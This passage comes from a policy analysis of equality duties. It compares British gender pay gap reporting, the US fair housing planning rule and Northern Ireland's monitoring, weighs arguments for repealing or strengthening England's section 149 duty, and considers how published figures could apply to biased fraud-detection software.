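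### Gender pay gap reporting

Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay and bonuses, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale, but they do not have to reduce the gap.

*Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) compared firms just above and just below the 250-employee threshold, using a survey of 1% of the country's workers from 2013 to 2021. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule. Afterwards, the hourly pay gap in the larger firms, which had been about £2.60, shrank by 19%, or roughly 50p, relative to the smaller firms.

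The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, by 2.9% relative to the smaller firms. Women's pay did not visibly change. There were weak signs that the larger firms were trying to hire more women into better-paid jobs, so some women may still have benefited.

The estimate covers only firms with 200 to 300 employees and becomes less precise after 2019. It also becomes smaller and is no longer statistically significant when it includes the effect of people joining and leaving. In the figures that all large employers publish, the median gap has stayed at 12% to 13%.

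Blundell and colleagues think publicity matters, though they call their evidence suggestive. Firms with larger published pay gaps did worse in surveys of their reputation, and firms that had spent more on advertising narrowed their gaps more. Another team found no effect in Austria, where firms share pay data only with employees or their representatives. But researchers found that men's pay growth slowed under a similar internal rule in Denmark, so publication may not be essential.

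All the firms covered by Britain's gender pay gap reporting rule were deemed to have complied by 2020, although in one survey from before the rule, only 3% had published their gap. The rule applies to employers with at least 250 employees, so it is clear who must comply, whereas New York's law on hiring software lets each employer judge whether its software is important enough to need an audit. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also take an employer that does not publish to court, where it faces an unlimited fine.

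### American housing plans

The US Fair Housing Act requires the federal housing department, HUD, to "affirmatively further" fair housing, which includes tackling segregation. Cities and counties that receive HUD grants have the same duty. For years they had to write an analysis of local obstacles to fair housing but did not have to send it to HUD.

A 2015 rule from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) required its grantees to draw up a fair housing plan using data and public consultation and submit it for review. *Fair Housing, Unfair Housing* (2021) notes that HUD's review was deferential. HUD could reject a plan only if the plan was inconsistent with civil rights law or substantially incomplete.

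Steil and Kelly (2020) found in *The Fairest of Them All* that cities set significantly more robust goals under the new rule. According to PRRAC, a civil rights research group, Steil and Kelly compared the first 28 plans with the same places' earlier ones and looked for goals with a measurable target or a commitment to a new policy. Places with more local capacity were more likely to set such goals.

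This is evidence of better paperwork, since a city can promise 500 affordable homes in a wealthy district and never build them. The study also had no comparison group, and the first places to file may not have been typical. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Homeownership in Assessments of Fair Housing* (2022) found varied results on homeownership goals and cited the pandemic and the rule's early suspension as obstacles to progress.

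HUD suspended its fair housing rule in 2018, after only 49 places had submitted plans. *Survival of the Fairest* (Steil and Kelly 2019) reports that the department cited the cost of running the rule and the large share of plans that had failed. The high failure rate could mean that the requirements were too demanding for cities, or that officials had begun to check the plans. The Biden administration restored parts of the rule in 2021. A replacement announced in February 2025 requires only that a city certify that it is promoting fair housing, according to LeadingAge's *HUD Terminates Fair Housing Rule*. The attorneys general of 17 states and Washington DC objected (State Attorneys General 2025).

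### Published figures, enforcers and required action

| Duty | What is public about each body | Who enforces it | What a poor result requires | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, since 1990 | Its workforce figures, every year | A specialist commission | Corrective action, often under an agreement | More mixed workforces |
| British pay gap rules | Its pay gap, every year | The EHRC, for failure to publish | Nothing | A smaller gap in firms near the threshold |
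| US housing rule, 2015 to 2018 | Its plan | HUD, with a light review | Goals in the plan | Stronger goals; no measured effect on housing |
| Section 149 in England | Equality information of its own choosing | The EHRC and the courts | Consideration | No comparable study |

In both schemes with a measured effect on people, the public can see the same measure for every employer each year, and an agency can punish employers that withhold it. Section 149 has an enforcer, but English authorities choose what to publish, so nobody can rank them on, for example, how often their software wrongly flags women.

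The pay gap narrowed even though the law required no action, so a duty to act may not always be necessary. Such a duty probably helps, though. In Northern Ireland, every regulated employer had to report its figures, and those that had also agreed to take specific steps improved more.

Three schemes are too few to separate the effect of publication from the effect of enforcement. They also differ in purpose, and Northern Ireland's employers faced political pressure that most British councils do not face.

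### The case for repeal

Badenoch, who wants Parliament to abolish the duty, commissioned legal advice from a group led by the barrister Andrew Dinsmore. The Fairness and Meritocracy Commission's *The Public Sector Services Test* sets out Dinsmore's argument that officials become too cautious because nobody can tell in advance which private bodies owe the duty, how much they must find out, or what a court will do about a breach. He also considers the duty unnecessary, because the Act bans discrimination and judges can already overturn a decision that ignored relevant facts.

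Dinsmore is right that the duty is unclear. Andrews said the court should decide whether the minister had enough information, but Dinsmore cites later cases in which judges asked only whether an authority's choice about how far to enquire was irrational. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* asked whether the police had done everything they reasonably could. A council lawyer advising on fraud software would struggle to say which test applies. Dinsmore also cites a 2025 case in which the chief constable of Northumbria wrongly thought the duty required her to let officers march in a Pride parade. A government review in 2013 found that uncertainty made authorities too cautious and recommended another review in 2016, which never took place.

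His claim that other law already does the same job is weaker. Judges do expect ministers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves, but without section 149 a police force could more easily decide that it did not need to investigate bias. Lord Neuberger expected the duty to make a difference in some cases, and it did in *Griffiths*. South Wales Police would still have lost on privacy and data protection, but probably nobody would have told it to test for bias.

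Dinsmore describes "a tidal wave of legal challenges", but Neckles's count averages about ten judgments a year. That count excludes settled claims and stops in 2014. Dinsmore reviewed a sample of 70 cases under the 2010 Act but gives no success rate or cost, and he warns against generalising from them.

He suspects that the duty affects decisions as well as procedure, because an authority that has lost in court will change its mind to appease the claimant. He mentions *Bracking* as a claim meant to cancel a decision, but in that case the government made the same decision again within four months. Some authorities probably do give way, and if so, the duty has an effect that other law does not, which undermines the argument that it is redundant.

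In *Some More Equal Than Others*, a report for the Prosperity Institute think tank, Seghal Cuthbert and Loutfi (2026) object to the principle of a positive duty. They think the law should forbid particular acts of discrimination and otherwise leave people free. In their view, section 149 assumes that discrimination is normal and encourages public bodies to favour some groups. Their main public-sector example is an NHS trust in York that offered separate training to staff from ethnic minorities.

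That example mostly concerns a different part of the Act, the rules on positive action, which would still allow such schemes if Parliament repealed only section 149. Seghal Cuthbert and Loutfi also treat the duty to reduce socio-economic disadvantage as part of section 149, but it is a separate duty that does not apply in England. They have a point about incentives, since a nervous manager may find a visible scheme for one group easier to defend than a careful analysis that leads to no change.

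Dinsmore's proposal would leave the woman in the slow queue with the bans on discrimination, but one of Seghal Cuthbert and Loutfi's options would also abolish the ban on indirect discrimination. She could then sue only for direct discrimination, which hardly helps when the software never received data on her sex.

### The case for a stronger duty

Other critics think the duty is too weak. Sandra Fredman, a law professor at Oxford, has argued that an authority can have due regard to equality and then do nothing, and has favoured a duty to act. The outcome of *Bracking* supports her argument. Bob Hepple, a Cambridge lawyer whose work in the late 1990s helped lead to the Equality Act, thought a duty to reflect would work only if the people affected had a say and an agency could step in when an organisation did not improve, as one could in Northern Ireland.

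In the tuition fees case, Lord Justice Elias explained why courts stop at due regard. If they decided how much weight equality deserved, he said, "unelected judges" could review the merits of almost any public decision. Voters can punish a decision to close a fund to save money, but they do not know about the threshold on a police database, so his argument has less force for that threshold.

In Australia, Victoria's Equal Opportunity Act 2010 requires employers, schools, landlords and businesses that serve the public to take "reasonable and proportionate measures" to eliminate discrimination, sexual harassment and victimisation as far as possible. What is reasonable depends on factors such as the organisation's size and resources and the cost of the measure. Nobody can sue over a breach of this duty alone, but the state's equality commission can investigate.

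In December 2022 Australia's federal parliament imposed a similar duty on employers nationwide, covering sexual harassment, sex discrimination and related conduct at work. Since December 2023 the Australian Human Rights Commission has been able to investigate suspected breaches without a complaint, issue compliance notices and ask a court to enforce them. Britain has required employers to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their staff since October 2024.

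Under a duty like Victoria's, the invented council would need a good reason to keep the earnings variable, such as a large rise in undetected fraud without it, because dropping it would be cheap. The duty would also apply to the bank that scores mortgage applicants. Ewert won his case in Canada under a duty to take "all reasonable steps".

The drawback is that somebody has to decide which measures were reasonable, and a council might learn the answer only after an investigation. No study appears to have measured whether Victoria's duty has reduced discrimination since it took effect in 2011, and the federal duty is too new to judge.

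### From workforces to software

Software should be easier to correct than a workforce. An employer in Northern Ireland had to wait for people to leave before it could hire others, whereas the Metropolitan Police raised its threshold in a day. Enforcement may also work better. McCrudden and colleagues think voluntary agreements succeeded because senior managers who believed in them made junior staff take them seriously. But once a police force has locked a threshold, its operators can't change it, whatever they think of equality law, and an inspector can check the setting in a minute.

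Police can reverse a change to the threshold as quickly as they made it, as the police chiefs' council showed in 2024. Annual reporting, as used for the pay gap, would miss a change that lasted a few months, so a force would have to publish its threshold and error rates whenever either changed.

The pay gap study also suggests that a published ratio can improve without helping the disadvantaged group. The invented council could close its gap by raising the share of men it checks to 13%, the same as for women. It would then check 520 men instead of 220, so 300 more men would wait six weeks and no woman would wait any less. A useful rule would have to require publishing the number of honest people delayed in each group alongside the ratio.

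Many agencies could not currently produce such figures. Northern Ireland's employers know their workers' community background because the law requires them to find out, if necessary from information such as the schools a worker attended. DWP does not know the race or religion of many claimants. Guessing these from names or schools would be intrusive, and the guesses would be least reliable for small groups.

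Public pressure may also be weaker on DWP than on firms. A firm with a large pay gap risks losing staff and customers, which may be why firms that advertised heavily responded more. Benefit claimants cannot switch to another provider, and voters may not mind if a fraud check delays the wrong people. A published gap would put pressure on DWP mainly through MPs, journalists and the courts.
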